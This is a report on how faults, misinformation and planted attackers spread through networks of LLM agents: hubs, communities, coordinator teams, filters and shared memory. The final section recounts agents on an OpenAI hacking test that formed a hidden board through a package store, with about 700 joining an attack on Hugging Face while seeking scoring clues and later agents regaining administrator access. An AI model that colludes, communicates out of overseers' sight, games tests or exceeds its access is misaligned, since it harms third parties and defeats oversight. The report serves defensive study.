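*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing communities and hubs. Ten agents based on the small open model Qwen2.5 7B played simple economic games for 20 rounds. A one-way link let an agent see another agent's past moves. Each network had 40 such links in one of four arrangements, including one with hubs and one with two communities joined by a narrow bridge.

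In one game, each agent had 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pool. A token in the pool earned the group five tokens but returned only half a token to the agent that gave it, so each agent was better off letting the others contribute. The reported earnings imply that agents gave about 12 tokens per round in the hub network and about 7 in the community network.

In a second game, going to a bar was worthwhile only if fewer than seven of the ten agents went. In a third, a shared project paid out only after the group had contributed enough. Agents in the community network earned less than those in the hub network in all three games, by 30% in the first, 33% in the second and 13% in the third. The layout made little or no difference in three other games, in which an agent's own interest and the group's largely coincided.

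In a third layout, every agent had the same number of neighbours. The communities did clearly worse than this layout only in the first game, which had the common pool. In the other two games, the difference was within the margins of error, so the evidence against communities is strongest for the first.

Ilami and Heydari suggest that low contributions persisted inside each community because agents moved towards what they saw their neighbours do, and the narrow bridge brought in too little influence from the other side to correct this. They add that they cannot establish this from their data, because the community network also had the highest clustering and the slowest mixing of the four. In the first game, the group did best with no links, which suggests that agents mainly learned to give less by watching one another.

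These results count against communities only for faults that can start in several places at once. Every agent had a reason from the first round to hold back, so the behaviour could start in both communities, and a boundary between them could not prevent that. The hubs were not attacked, and the ranking might have changed if one had been set to contribute nothing in every round. Every agent also received a summary of the whole group's result after each round, which passed information between the communities without using the bridge.

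A direct test would be to plant the same fault in a community network and a hub-heavy one with equal numbers of links, but no published experiment with AI agents appears to have done this. Passaro and colleagues planted seeds in hub-heavy networks, as did Baumann and Starnini, but neither study included a network with communities. Any claim about whether communities of AI agents contain a planted fault better than hubs is therefore still a prediction from models and measured response curves.

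## Hubs are hard to tip and costly to lose

A hub reads the output of many agents, so it encounters more faults, and its own faults spread further because many agents read its output. Whether reading from more agents makes a hub more or less likely to pick up a fault depends on how the fault spreads.

Suppose 5% of agents, chosen at random, are faulty. The table shows the chance that a sound agent becomes faulty in the next step.

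| Rule | Agent with 4 neighbours | Hub with 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| An agent fails when at least 18% of its neighbours are faulty | 19% | about 0.0002% |
| Each faulty neighbour passes on the fault with a probability of 10% | 2% | 39% |

In both rows, about five of the hub's neighbours are faulty. Under the first rule, the hub fails only when at least eighteen of its neighbours are faulty, while an agent with four neighbours fails as soon as one of them does. Under the second rule, each of those faulty neighbours has a chance of passing the fault to the hub, and working neighbours do not reduce that chance.

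A faulty hub is dangerous under both rules because so many agents read it. Many of its readers have few other neighbours, so the hub makes up a large share of what they read and can tip them by itself. *Degree Correlations Amplify the Growth of Cascades in Networks* (2018) notes that in threshold models, well-connected nodes influence more nodes once they switch, but poorly connected nodes are more likely to switch.

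### Why unequal degrees can stop a random fault

Watts compared ordinary random graphs with random graphs whose degrees follow a power law. In a power-law network, the share of agents with k neighbours is proportional to k^(−γ), which falls slowly enough as k grows that a few agents have very many neighbours. With γ = 2.5 and the same average degree and threshold in both kinds of network, the power-law networks were much less vulnerable to random shocks.

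In a simplified network, 96% of agents have two neighbours and 4% have 52, for an average of four. Every agent has a threshold of 0.18, so a hub switches only when at least ten of its neighbours are faulty, while an ordinary agent needs just one. Hubs hold 52% of all link ends, so a link from a faulty agent leads to a hub just over half of the time, and the fault stops there. Otherwise it leads to an ordinary agent, which switches and has one other link. Each link therefore leads on average to 0.48 new ones, and the fault dies out. In the random graph with the same average degree, each link leads to about 1.7 new ones, so a single fault can become a global cascade.

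In a very large network of this kind, a fault in an ordinary agent spreads to about two others on average, and a fault in a hub spreads to about 48. Neither fault spreads through the whole network. But the 48 agents lie on 52 chains that all end at hubs, and in a small network the chains all end at the same few hubs. With 120 ordinary agents and five hubs, a faulty hub would give each of the other four about ten faulty neighbours, which is the number needed to make a hub faulty, so the loss of one hub could bring down the rest.

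The protection also depends on how poorly connected the ordinary agents are. If 98% of agents have three neighbours and 2% have 53, the average is still four, but each link leads to 1.47 new ones and a global cascade is possible again. Hubs protect the network by taking up links that would otherwise join one vulnerable agent to another. *Degree Correlations Amplify the Growth of Cascades in Networks* supports this reading. It reports that the tendency of vulnerable nodes to link to each other tracked the danger of large cascades better than the usual measure, the tendency of nodes of similar degree to link to each other.

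When a network does allow global cascades, it matters a great deal whether the fault starts at a hub. Watts gives the probability that a faulty agent with k neighbours sets one off as

1 − (1 − S)^k

where S is the share of all agents that belong to the largest connected cluster of vulnerable ones. If S is 1%, an agent with four neighbours sets off a global cascade 4% of the time and a hub with 100 neighbours 63% of the time. The hub can do this although it is almost never vulnerable itself. An attacker who can choose where to start therefore gets far better odds than the average random fault would suggest.

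### When one contact is enough

Under single-contact spread the hub's resistance disappears, and only the damage it can do remains. Let p be the probability that one faulty neighbour passes on the fault, z the average degree, and ⟨k²⟩ the average of the squared degrees. In a large random network with any mix of degrees, the fault can grow if

p > z / (⟨k²⟩ − z)

Hubs account for most of ⟨k²⟩ because it squares each agent's degree. In the network with 4% hubs, ⟨k²⟩ is 112, so the fault can grow once p exceeds 4/108, or 3.7%. In the random graph with the same average degree, p has to exceed 25%. So although the hub network stopped the threshold fault, a single-contact fault can grow in it at about one-seventh of the p required in the random graph.

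The classic result about epidemics on networks takes this to its limit. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe it for infections from which nodes recover and which they can catch again. In the standard approximation, the infection persists if the infection rate divided by the recovery rate exceeds

z / ⟨k²⟩

In a power-law network with γ between 2 and 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network gets larger, so this critical value falls towards zero. An infection can therefore persist in a large enough network, no matter how rarely a contact passes it on or how quickly nodes recover.

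Real networks are finite, and something usually limits how many neighbours a node can have. An AI agent, for example, can read only so much text. The critical value is then above zero, but Pastor-Satorras and colleagues warn that a calculation which ignores unequal degrees can still overestimate it by a factor of ten or more. They also note that, in the same approximation, the share of infected nodes stays very small just above the critical value and rises only slowly as the infection rate increases. A fault that can't be eradicated may therefore affect few agents at any one time.

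Hubs also speed up the early spread. In simulations that Pastor-Satorras and colleagues review, the infection reached the hubs first, then nodes with progressively fewer neighbours. If no node recovers, the initial growth rate is proportional to (⟨k²⟩ − z)/z, so a fault would at first spread almost seven times as fast in the network with 4% hubs as in the random graph.

The same concentration makes the network easier to defend. If the hubs in this example were immune, each link from a faulty agent would lead to at most 0.48 new links on average, even if every contact passed on the fault. Protecting the hubs, which are 4% of the agents, would therefore stop every cascade that starts from a few faulty agents. In the random graph, protecting 4% of the agents at random would reduce the spread by only about 4%.

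### Sixteen agents in a star and in four cliques

A star and a community network, each with sixteen agents, can be compared directly. In the star, one central agent is linked to fifteen others, which have no other links. The community network has four cliques of four agents, joined in a ring by single links, or bridges. No agent is on more than one bridge, so each clique has two inner agents with three neighbours and two bridge agents with four. In both networks, one randomly chosen agent is faulty at the start, and any other agent fails when at least a share φ of its neighbours are faulty.

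Take φ = 0.3 first. In the star, the fault starts in an outer agent fifteen times out of sixteen. The centre then has one faulty neighbour out of fifteen, a share of 0.07, and stays sound, so the loss is one agent. If the fault starts at the centre, the only neighbour of every outer agent is faulty, and all sixteen fail. The average loss is

(15 × 1 + 1 × 16) / 16 ≈ 1.9

In the cliques, an inner agent beside the seed has one faulty neighbour out of three, a share of 0.33, and fails. A bridge agent beside the seed has one out of four, a share of 0.25, and does not fail at first. Once an inner agent has failed, each remaining bridge agent in the clique has at least two faulty neighbours out of four, so it fails too. The agent across each bridge has only one faulty neighbour out of four and does not fail. The cliques therefore always lose exactly four agents.

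At φ = 0.2, a 0.25 share of faulty neighbours is enough for the fault to cross the bridges, so the cliques lose all sixteen agents wherever it starts. At φ = 0.4, even one faulty neighbour out of three is too few to spread the fault, so the cliques lose only the seed. The star's results stay the same, because a single faulty neighbour can't tip the centre at any threshold above 0.07, and a faulty centre tips the outer agents at any threshold.

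| Threshold φ | Star, average loss | Star, worst case | Cliques, average and worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 16 | 1 |

The star has a lower average loss than the cliques at the two lower thresholds, but a higher one at the highest threshold. In the worst case, the cliques do at least as well as the star at all three. The star's average loss is therefore easier to predict for someone who doesn't know the agents' thresholds, as long as nobody can choose where the fault starts.

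When several faults occur at once, the star does better than the cliques up to a certain number of faults and then fails completely. At φ = 0.3, with four random faults, the star loses 7 agents on average and the cliques lose 11.6. With five, the star always loses all sixteen agents, because either the centre is among the five or five of its fifteen neighbours are faulty, a share of 0.33, which is above φ. The cliques lose 13.1 on average.

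The comparison is uneven because the cliques have 28 links and the star has only 15. Adding a ring of fifteen links among the outer agents would give the star 30 links and each outer agent three neighbours. At φ = 0.3, any single fault would then spread around the ring, tip the centre and cause all sixteen agents to fail. At φ = 0.4, no single fault would spread, even from the centre. The star's low average loss at φ = 0.3 thus comes as much from the lack of links between outer agents as from the hub.

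The low average loss also requires a threshold. Suppose instead that a single faulty neighbour makes an agent faulty 86% of the time, the rate at which GPT-4.1 agents cheated in Vaid's experiment after seeing one accepted cheat. A fault in an outer agent would then usually spread to the centre and from there to most of the other agents. The star would lose about 12 agents on average instead of 1.9.

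### A committed minority in the best-connected positions

In the largest simulations that placed faults at hubs, agents could drop the fault after adopting it. Passaro and colleagues had 10,000 simulated agents meet in pairs along the links of a network. In each meeting, both agents proposed one of two words and scored if the words matched. Each agent chose its word based on its memory of its last five meetings. The simulation looked up the probability of each word in a table extracted earlier from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B or Phi-4, instead of querying a language model each time. All agents started with the same word, except for a committed minority that always used the other.

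The table gives the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the agreed word in half of the runs. It covers four models and eleven pairs of words, with each word in a pair tested as the agreed one.

| Position of the committed agents | Hub-heavy network | Near-equal network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

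In the hub-heavy network, 260 well-placed agents had the same effect as 1,600 random ones or about 3,500 at the edges. This order held for every model and pair of words, apart from some ties. Position mattered much less in the near-equal network, where more than 80% of agents had four or five neighbours.

The reason may be that hubs take part in more meetings. In the standard version of the simulation, each meeting took place on a randomly chosen link, so an agent with 50 neighbours met others ten times as often as an agent with five. We calculate from the two networks' degree distributions that, for all three positions in the table, the committed agents held between 16% and 17% of all link ends in the hub-heavy network and about 13% in the near-equal network. On this reading, the committed agents needed a fixed share of the places in meetings wherever they sat, and a hub's influence came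 only from its number of links. Limiting how often a hub communicates might then weaken the attack, but Passaro and colleagues did not test this.

These results show what a faulty hub can do, but not whether hubs are hard to tip. The committed agents were stubborn from the start, so the results don't test how hard it would have been to tip them. The other agents responded to their last five meetings, not to the share of all their neighbours that used a word, so the hubs among them could not rely on a large number of unaffected neighbours to keep them from switching.

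When the committed agents were placed at random, a larger minority was needed to tip the hub-heavy network than the near-equal one. The number of links may explain this better than the protection that Watts found, because agents in the hub-heavy network had an average of 8.6 neighbours, compared with 4.8 in the near-equal one. Results from two networks without hubs also suggest that the number of links matters more. For GPT-4o, when the established word was the one that the model preferred, the median share required rose with the number of links, from 12.2% with exactly four neighbours each to 13.4% in the near-equal network, 15.4% in the hub-heavy one and 16.6% in a network where everyone could meet everyone and all agents had equal positions.

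The pattern held in only five of the eight combinations of model and established word. With Llama, it reversed when the established word was the preferred one, with 30.7% for agents with four neighbours and 23.7% for the fully connected population. These results do not support the general claim that more links make a population of agents harder to overturn.

Individual words also vary widely around these medians. For three pairs of words, QwQ agents gave up one of the two only when nearly 98% of the population was committed, even with the committed agents at the hubs. Some Llama conventions collapsed with 1 to 32 committed agents out of 10,000. A model's bias toward a word can therefore matter far more than the network.

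### When well-connected agents have lower thresholds

The protection Watts found assumes that a hub needs the same share of faulty neighbours as any other node to become faulty itself. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) extends the analysis to networks in which both degrees and thresholds vary, but still assigns thresholds independently of degree. It notes that a correlation between the two may change the cascade condition.

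The language-model agents that Baumann and Starnini measured have such a correlation. The share of contacts at which an agent became more likely than not to pass on a post fell from about 30% with 20 contacts to about 10% with 152. Baumann and Starnini also ran cascades through networks of 1,000 of these agents, connected either in a random graph with an average of five contacts or in a hub-heavy network with an average close to six. In the hub-heavy network, 71% of agents had three to five contacts, and the best-connected agent in any version had 155.

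The table shows how many seeds the post needed to reach half of the network. The seeds were randomly chosen agents that had already shared the post. The numbers are calculated from the measured response curves, and full simulations, which queried the model for every decision, gave similar results.

| Post | Random network | Hub-heavy network |
|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited" | 10.2% | 6.1% |
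| "Migration must be stopped" | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded" | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The hub-heavy network needed 24–40% fewer seeds, even though the seeds weren't aimed at hubs. A good explanation is that agents with more contacts need a smaller proportion of them to share a post before they are likely to share it too. If 10% of agents are seeds, a hub with 152 contacts has about 15 that have shared the post. The hub becomes more likely than not to share once 12 to 18 have, so it is close to tipping from the start. It would need at least 43 if the required proportion did not fall with the number of contacts. When the hub shares the post, it exposes 152 agents, most of which have only a few other contacts. For "Migration must be limited", agents with three to five contacts became more likely than not to share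 once 37–46% of their contacts, or roughly two, had done so. The hub alone therefore takes many of them about halfway.

Agents also got another chance to share with each further contact that did, so hubs got the most chances. Suppose that thresholds did not fall with degree, and that every agent had a 3% chance of sharing at each decision until 20% of its contacts had shared. An agent with five contacts would have one decision up to that point and a 3% chance of sharing. An agent with 100 contacts would have twenty decisions and a chance of

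1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

So a hub that reconsiders at every new exposure is easier to tip than its share of faulty neighbours suggests, even if each decision depends only on that share. A design that wakes the agent for every incoming message would produce this effect, and having the agent decide once, after it has read everything, would remove it.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Watts considered a single seed and Baumann and Starnini needed seeds in at least 4% of agents. An agent with ten contacts hardly ever shared a post that only two of them had shared, so a lone fault would seldom spread through even a modest hub. These agents may therefore still be protected against one random fault, but not against faults that appear in several places at once.

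Some of the gap between the networks may have other causes. The hub-heavy network averaged about one more contact per agent than the random network, and for three of the four posts, raising the random network's average from two contacts to five made the post spread more easily. About one in eight agents in the random network also had two contacts or fewer, while every agent in the hub-heavy network had at least three. All of these agents ran on one small model with one prompt. A comparison that changed only how unequally contacts were distributed would be more convincing, but Baumann and Starnini made that kind of comparison only to study prediction errors.

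A company that wants to know how its hubs and its ordinary agents will behave has to test each with about as many neighbours as it will really have. Baumann and Starnini tried to predict how posts would spread from the response of an agent with 155 contacts. They predicted that every post would take over every network from 0.5% of seeds if all agents respond alike to the same share of contacts, and that almost nothing would spread if all agents respond alike to the same number of contacts. Both predictions were badly wrong for nearly every post and network.

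### Which agents become hubs

Designers do not always decide which agents become hubs. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, let 100 agents build their own network while they answered questions or held debates. An agent sent another a message, and the receiver decided how strong their connection should be. Kinds of agent that already had many strong connections attracted more, so they ended up in the central positions. The procedure encouraged this by offering agents of the more prominent kind as partners more often.

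When all agents had the same instructions, the stronger model usually ended up at the centre. But agents told to explain answers became more central than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on a stronger model. The more careful agents may therefore end up at the edge of a network that grows this way.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the networks and followed true and false answers through five rounds of communication. False answers from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from agents at the edge often stayed contained. Correct, well-supported answers also spread better from the centre, so a hub can spread both corrections and faults. The experiment compared networks with reliable agents at the centre to networks with unreliable agents there, so it does not separate the effect of an agent's position from that of its quality.

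Weakening the hubs had mixed results for the same reason. When Zhang and Krishnamurthy weakened the links from the dominant kind of agent to the other kind, accuracy rose modestly if the dominant agents were the less reliable kind and fell if they were the more reliable kind.

A designer can choose which agents serve as hubs instead of removing the hubs. *Correlations between thresholds and degrees* (2017) analyses cascades in which a node's threshold depends on its degree, and treats assigning thresholds to nodes as a way to prevent cascades. For AI agents, this would mean putting the most resistant models, with the strictest instructions, in the best-connected positions. In the star of sixteen, one such agent at the centre would keep any single fault from spreading beyond where it started. Blocking every bridge between the four cliques in both directions would take eight such agents.

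## Small teams with a coordinator

AI agents often work in small teams in which a coordinator assigns tasks and collects the results. Such a team forms a star with the coordinator as its hub. A peer with many links reads what the others write and gives its own view. A coordinator can also check a worker's output, merge it with other results or discard it, so a worker's fault may never reach anyone else. But workers are expected to follow the coordinator's instructions, so a fault in those instructions can spread to the whole team.

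### What checking is worth

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares a coordinator that checks its workers' results with a combiner that only joins them together. In its simple model, n workers make errors independently, each with probability p, and the team fails if even one error survives. If the coordinator catches each error with probability d, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

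A team of four workers that each make an error 5% of the time would fail 18.5% of the time without checks, but only 3.9% of the time if the coordinator caught 80% of errors. If the coordinator also spoiled the result 5% of the time through its own mistakes, the team would fail 8.7% of the time, and the coordinator would contribute to more than half of those failures.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of up to four agents with single agents on six sets of tasks, including financial research and software repair. It calculated an error amplification factor for each arrangement, with a single agent set at 1.

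| Arrangement | Error amplification |
|---|---|
| Workers on their own, results joined without comparison | 17.2 |
| Every agent reads every other | 7.8 |
| Coordinator, plus some links between workers | 5.1 |
| Coordinator only | 4.4 |

These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, which Kim and colleagues inferred from the amount of text the agents produced. They do not count mistakes, so they favour coordinators less strongly than they seem to. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The amplification factor also did not help predict a team's success once the statistical model included other measures of coordination, such as efficiency.

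The largest gap in the table is between teams that compared results and teams that did not. The gap between teams with a coordinator and fully connected teams is smaller. Teams with a coordinator did slightly better at financial analysis and software repair, and worse at web browsing, office tasks and planning. The agents made the errors themselves, so the results provide little evidence of how either kind of team would handle a deliberate attack.

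### Faulty coordinators and faulty workers

A coordinator's checks protect the team against faulty workers, but not against the coordinator's own errors. Xie and colleagues tested teams of one coordinator and three workers in CrewAI and LangGraph, two software frameworks for building agent teams. They planted an error in either the coordinator or a worker and measured how far it spread.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, compared positions in teams of six agents. Each team discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds while one attacker kept defending a wrong answer. The researchers used only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker, and measured how often honest agents gave up a correct answer. The table shows the results, averaged over six language models in the second study.

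| Team | Fault at the hub | Fault at an outer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| Abedini and colleagues, star of six | 65% | 24% |

In a fully connected team of six, the attacker succeeded 33% of the time. A star is therefore safer than a fully connected team if the attacker is an outer agent, but about twice as vulnerable if it is the hub. If the attacker were equally likely to be any of the six agents, the star's average would be

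(65% + 5 × 24%) / 6 ≈ 31%

That is almost the same as the fully connected team's 33%, so an average over all positions would hide the effect of the layout.

The hub in the study by Abedini and colleagues was a peer with more links. It answered the same questions as everyone else and, unlike a true coordinator, could not assign work or discard a result. The CrewAI and LangGraph coordinators could do both, which may be why errors from workers spread less there. But the two studies used different tasks, models and measures, so they don't show that the coordinators' checking alone explains the difference between 24% and 10–16%.

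### An early result about stars

The best-known early result on this question is the 29.7% fall in a star network's accuracy reported in *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Six agents judged whether factual statements were true, and one of them spread misinformation. All six ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The five honest agents judged 95.0% of the statements correctly before reading one another's answers and 66.8% after ten rounds, a fall of 28.2 percentage points, or 29.7% of the starting value.

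This "star" also had links between its outer agents. Yu and colleagues report a centrality score of 0.544 for the attacker, which is exactly the score of a hub whose five neighbours also form a ring. The result therefore concerns a faulty hub and does not show what a faulty worker would have done.

In the fully connected team, accuracy fell only to 80.4%, even though all five honest agents read the attacker there too. The difference may come from how many other agents they read. Each honest agent read five agents, including the attacker, in the fully connected team, but only three in the star with its ring. This fits the share rule, under which each sound neighbour dilutes the influence of a faulty one. Workers in a pure star read only the hub, so they would not have this protection.

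The kind of fault mattered at least as much as the layout. A faulty hub has little effect if each agent it addresses rejects the message. On mathematical problems, accuracy in the star fell only from 86.7% to 84.8%, perhaps because agents could work out the answers themselves. When the attacker defended prejudiced statements, the honest agents in every layout still recognised them as biased at least 99.6% of the time.

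In the first version of the paper, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also concluded that networks are safer when agents are further from the attacker on average. The published version no longer lists distance among the traits of a safe network. The evidence for distance was thin because the experiment could not separate its effect from that of having few readers. Accuracy held up best in a chain, at 84.2%, but the attacker's centrality score implies that it was at one end, where only one agent read its output directly.

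Abedini and colleagues used newer models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and their results support the idea that a faulty hub does the most damage. Their comparison is also cleaner because they moved the attacker between positions in the same star network.

### Why two coordinators can behave differently

Teams with the same layout can differ widely in how well they resist an attack. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim and checked whether it reached the team's final result. It seldom did when they stated it plainly. When they disguised it to look legitimate, it succeeded in 98–100% of runs in LangGraph but only 32–52% in CrewAI, although both frameworks use a coordinator with workers around it. The gap probably comes from how the coordinator selects and passes on information, which a diagram of the links does not show.

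Xie and colleagues also planted an outdated notice in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks they tested, all agents ended up relying on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer. A reviewer that works from the same false premise as the other agents may have no reason to question it.

The same study measured how a codeword spread through teams of five. The codeword had no meaning, so agents could not judge whether it was true. The researchers ran 20 trials of five rounds for each layout, then fitted the model in which each faulty neighbour acts independently.

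| Layout | Infection rate per neighbour and round | Recovery rate per round | Final share with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| One-way chain | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Fully connected | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |

Agents hardly ever dropped the codeword once they had it. The infection rate was nearly twice as high in the star as in the fully connected team, although it should not depend on the layout if each neighbour acts independently. This may be because each message has less influence on an agent that reads several. The fitting method may also have contributed, because it ignored where the codeword started and gave every agent the same initial chance of having it.

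The early-growth condition from the beginning of this report, β × ρ > δ, can fail to predict spread through a pipeline, where a fault can pass from one end to the other without circulating. In a one-way chain, nothing an agent writes comes back to it, so ρ is zero and the condition predicts no growth. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain.

### How one stubborn agent wins

Abedini and colleagues explain their results with a model of human opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In a simplified version, an agent's opinion is its confidence in the attacker's answer, from 0 to 1. In each round, the agent takes a weighted average of its original opinion, its current one and those of its neighbours:

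new opinion = γ × original + (1 − γ) × [α × current + (1 − α) × neighbours' average]

Here γ measures how strongly the agent sticks to its original opinion, and α measures how strongly it resists moving from its current one. The attacker never changes its opinion.

If γ is zero for all the honest agents, the attacker eventually convinces everyone it can reach, directly or through others. Each round moves them slightly towards the attacker's answer, and nothing pulls them back. The attacker needs no special skill or trust. It can even be an outer agent, although convincing the others then takes longer.

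With γ above zero, the honest agents settle somewhere between their original opinion and the attacker's. Their neighbours then determine a share ψ of an agent's final opinion:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

For example, ψ is about 0.8 when γ is 0.11 and α is 0.5. If the hub is the attacker, it is the workers' only neighbour, so workers that were initially certain its answer was wrong end up about 80% confident in it. In this example, the workers' lasting attachment to the right answer does not protect them, even though they are the majority.

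The agents exchanged ordinary messages and reported their confidence after each round, without calculating these averages. The model still explained 85–98% of the variation in those reports, depending on the language model and task. When the researchers fitted it to the earlier rounds only, it explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three.

Opinions in this model shift gradually and agents never give way suddenly, so this is neither single-contact spread nor threshold spread. The model suits discussions in which agents can be partly convinced, but is less suited to injected instructions, which an agent either follows or does not.

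### Three protections and what they cost

The model suggests three ways to weaken an attacker, one of which is to add honest agents. When Abedini and colleagues increased the team from four agents to eight, attacks generally succeeded less often, but the benefit was smallest when the attacker was the hub. Yu and colleagues found that, with an attacker at the hub, accuracy fell from 74.9% with seven honest agents to 71.1% with nine. Each extra agent also costs money to run.

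Another protection is to instruct the honest agents to be more stubborn or persuasive. This worked for most models but helped little with Ministral 14B, the smallest of the six, which did not reliably keep to its assigned character. Stubbornness also makes it harder for agents to agree when they should, and a stubborn agent that is honest but mistaken can pull the others towards its error.

Using a larger model may not help either. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that large models almost always converged on one answer and rarely corrected errors, while small ones stayed more independent. But Ministral 14B was the easiest model to mislead in the study by Abedini and colleagues. A company would therefore have to test the model it plans to use as coordinator rather than choose one by size alone.

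The third protection is to reduce trust in unreliable agents. Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner test every agent on ten questions with known answers, then attach a trust score to each agent's messages. For the five models tested, this cut the attack's success rate from 9–49% to 2–21%. But if the attacker answered the test questions correctly and turned hostile afterwards, the rate rose to 46–95%, because the honest agents trusted it. Rechecking agents on a random fifth of the later questions brought the rate down to 8–36%, but for three of the five models it was still higher than with no protection.

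This protection needs an owner who knows some of the answers and can hide the tests among ordinary work. In the model, it also fails against a faulty hub, because lowering trust in one neighbour shifts weight to the others, and the hub is a worker's only neighbour in a star. The reported averages combine all positions, so they do not show whether real agents with a distrusted hub would fall back on their own judgement.

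### Checking the messages instead

Xie and colleagues put a filter between the agents without changing the agents or their links. The filter splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets confirmed claims through and returns contradicted ones to the sender for correction. Its fastest setting passes the remaining claims on with a warning, the middle one verifies those from hubs, and the strictest verifies all of them.

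Without the filter, about 2% of attacked runs ended with a clean result. With it, the average was 89% on the fastest setting, 93% on the middle one and 94% on the strictest. The strictest setting used nearly three times as much text processing per usable result as the fastest.

The filter was less effective in the LangGraph star. For one kind of disguised attack, all three settings kept only 77% of results clean, compared with 96–100% in a fully connected team. The middle setting roughly halved the filter's overhead in the other two frameworks but barely reduced it in the star, probably because so many of a star's messages come from its coordinator that checking those means checking nearly everything.

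The filter had to block false claims to be effective. When it detected them but did not block them, only 3% of results were clean, even though the system used more than four times as much processing as with no filter. Vaid's agents likewise still copied cheats that had been rejected, so a coordinator should remove the faults it notices rather than just label them.

These results may be optimistic for real use, because the filter checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built. Many teams work on questions for which no such knowledge base exists.

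### From six agents to hundreds

In a team of six, a single attacker makes up a sixth of the agents. The table uses the opinion model to give a rough idea of how team size affects the outcome. It shows the honest agents' average final confidence in the attacker's answer, assuming that ψ is 0.8, that honest agents start out certain the attacker is wrong, and that they weight all their neighbours equally.

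| Attacker's position | Team of 6 | Network of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 80% | 80% |
| Any agent in a fully connected network | 44% | 4% |
| Outer agent of a star | 28% | 2% |

A larger network dilutes the influence of an ordinary agent but not that of a hub. Small teams may therefore exaggerate the danger from a faulty worker and understate how much worse a faulty hub is. However, this assumes that agents give all their neighbours equal weight, which is generous. If the attacker still held a fifth of its neighbours' attention in a very large network, the figures would be 44% in a fully connected network and 26% for an outer agent of a star, almost the same as in a team of six.

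The model also leaves out the limits on how much a coordinator can check. Suppose 200 workers each make an error 5% of the time, or ten errors per round on average. A coordinator can examine 20 results properly and catches 80% of the errors in them. A single coordinator would catch 0.8 errors on average and let 9.2 through. Ten coordinators with 20 workers each would catch eight and let two through. A detection rate measured in a team of five is therefore a poor guide to how a coordinator would perform with 200 workers, but it could apply to each small team within a larger network.

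Those ten teams are communities with a hub inside each. A faulty coordinator would mislead at most 20 workers instead of 200, as long as the other coordinators did not adopt its fault. But ten coordinators could fail instead of one, so if each were as likely to fail as the single coordinator, the average number of workers misled by random coordinator faults would stay the same. The division would still improve the worst case and the checking of workers. Putting another coordinator in charge of the ten would bring back the original worst case, because its orders could reach all 200 workers through the coordinators below it.

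## Shared boards, shared memory and shared models

Ten teams, each with its own coordinator, may not be separate communities if their agents all use the same knowledge base, task list or code repository. Reading another agent's entry in any of these links the two agents, just as reading a message from it does.

Suppose 100 agents work in ten teams of ten. Every agent reads its nine teammates, and ten two-way bridges join the teams in a ring, which makes 920 one-way links. If all the agents also write to one shared file and read everything in it, the total rises to 9,900 because each agent now reads the other 99, even though the organisation chart would still show ten teams.

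The file acts as a hub, but it lacks the resistance a hub agent can have because it has no threshold for accepting entries. Every reader sees the first faulty entry anyone writes, and the entry remains after its author has stopped.

How fast the fault then spreads depends on how much the agents read. Suppose the shared file holds one entry from each of the 100 agents, one entry is faulty, and every agent reads ten entries at random. About ten agents see the faulty entry, and if each has a 30% chance of adopting the fault, about three become faulty. If each team of ten had its own file and read all of it, nine other agents would see the entry and about three would adopt the fault. The initial spread is almost the same, but with separate files the fault can reach only the ten agents on that team unless it crosses a bridge to another.

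### Agents that were meant to have no links

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, so the intended network had no links. But the agents could all install software from the same internal package store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

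On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the store, where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised board. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used it, and about 700 of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were looking for clues about how the test was scored.

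OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an earlier board, made up of notes that agents had been leaving one another in the store since May. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the notes. The leaders handling the outage did not yet know how much the agents had been communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board by the next day. OpenAI notes in the accompanying technical report that it had trained the model behind most of the activity while the earlier board existed. Erasing a hub may therefore achieve little if the agents have learned to build another.

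A store can also connect agents that never run at the same time. On 19 July, agents based on a different model regained administrator access to the package store by using material that earlier agents had left there.

### What the different counts cover

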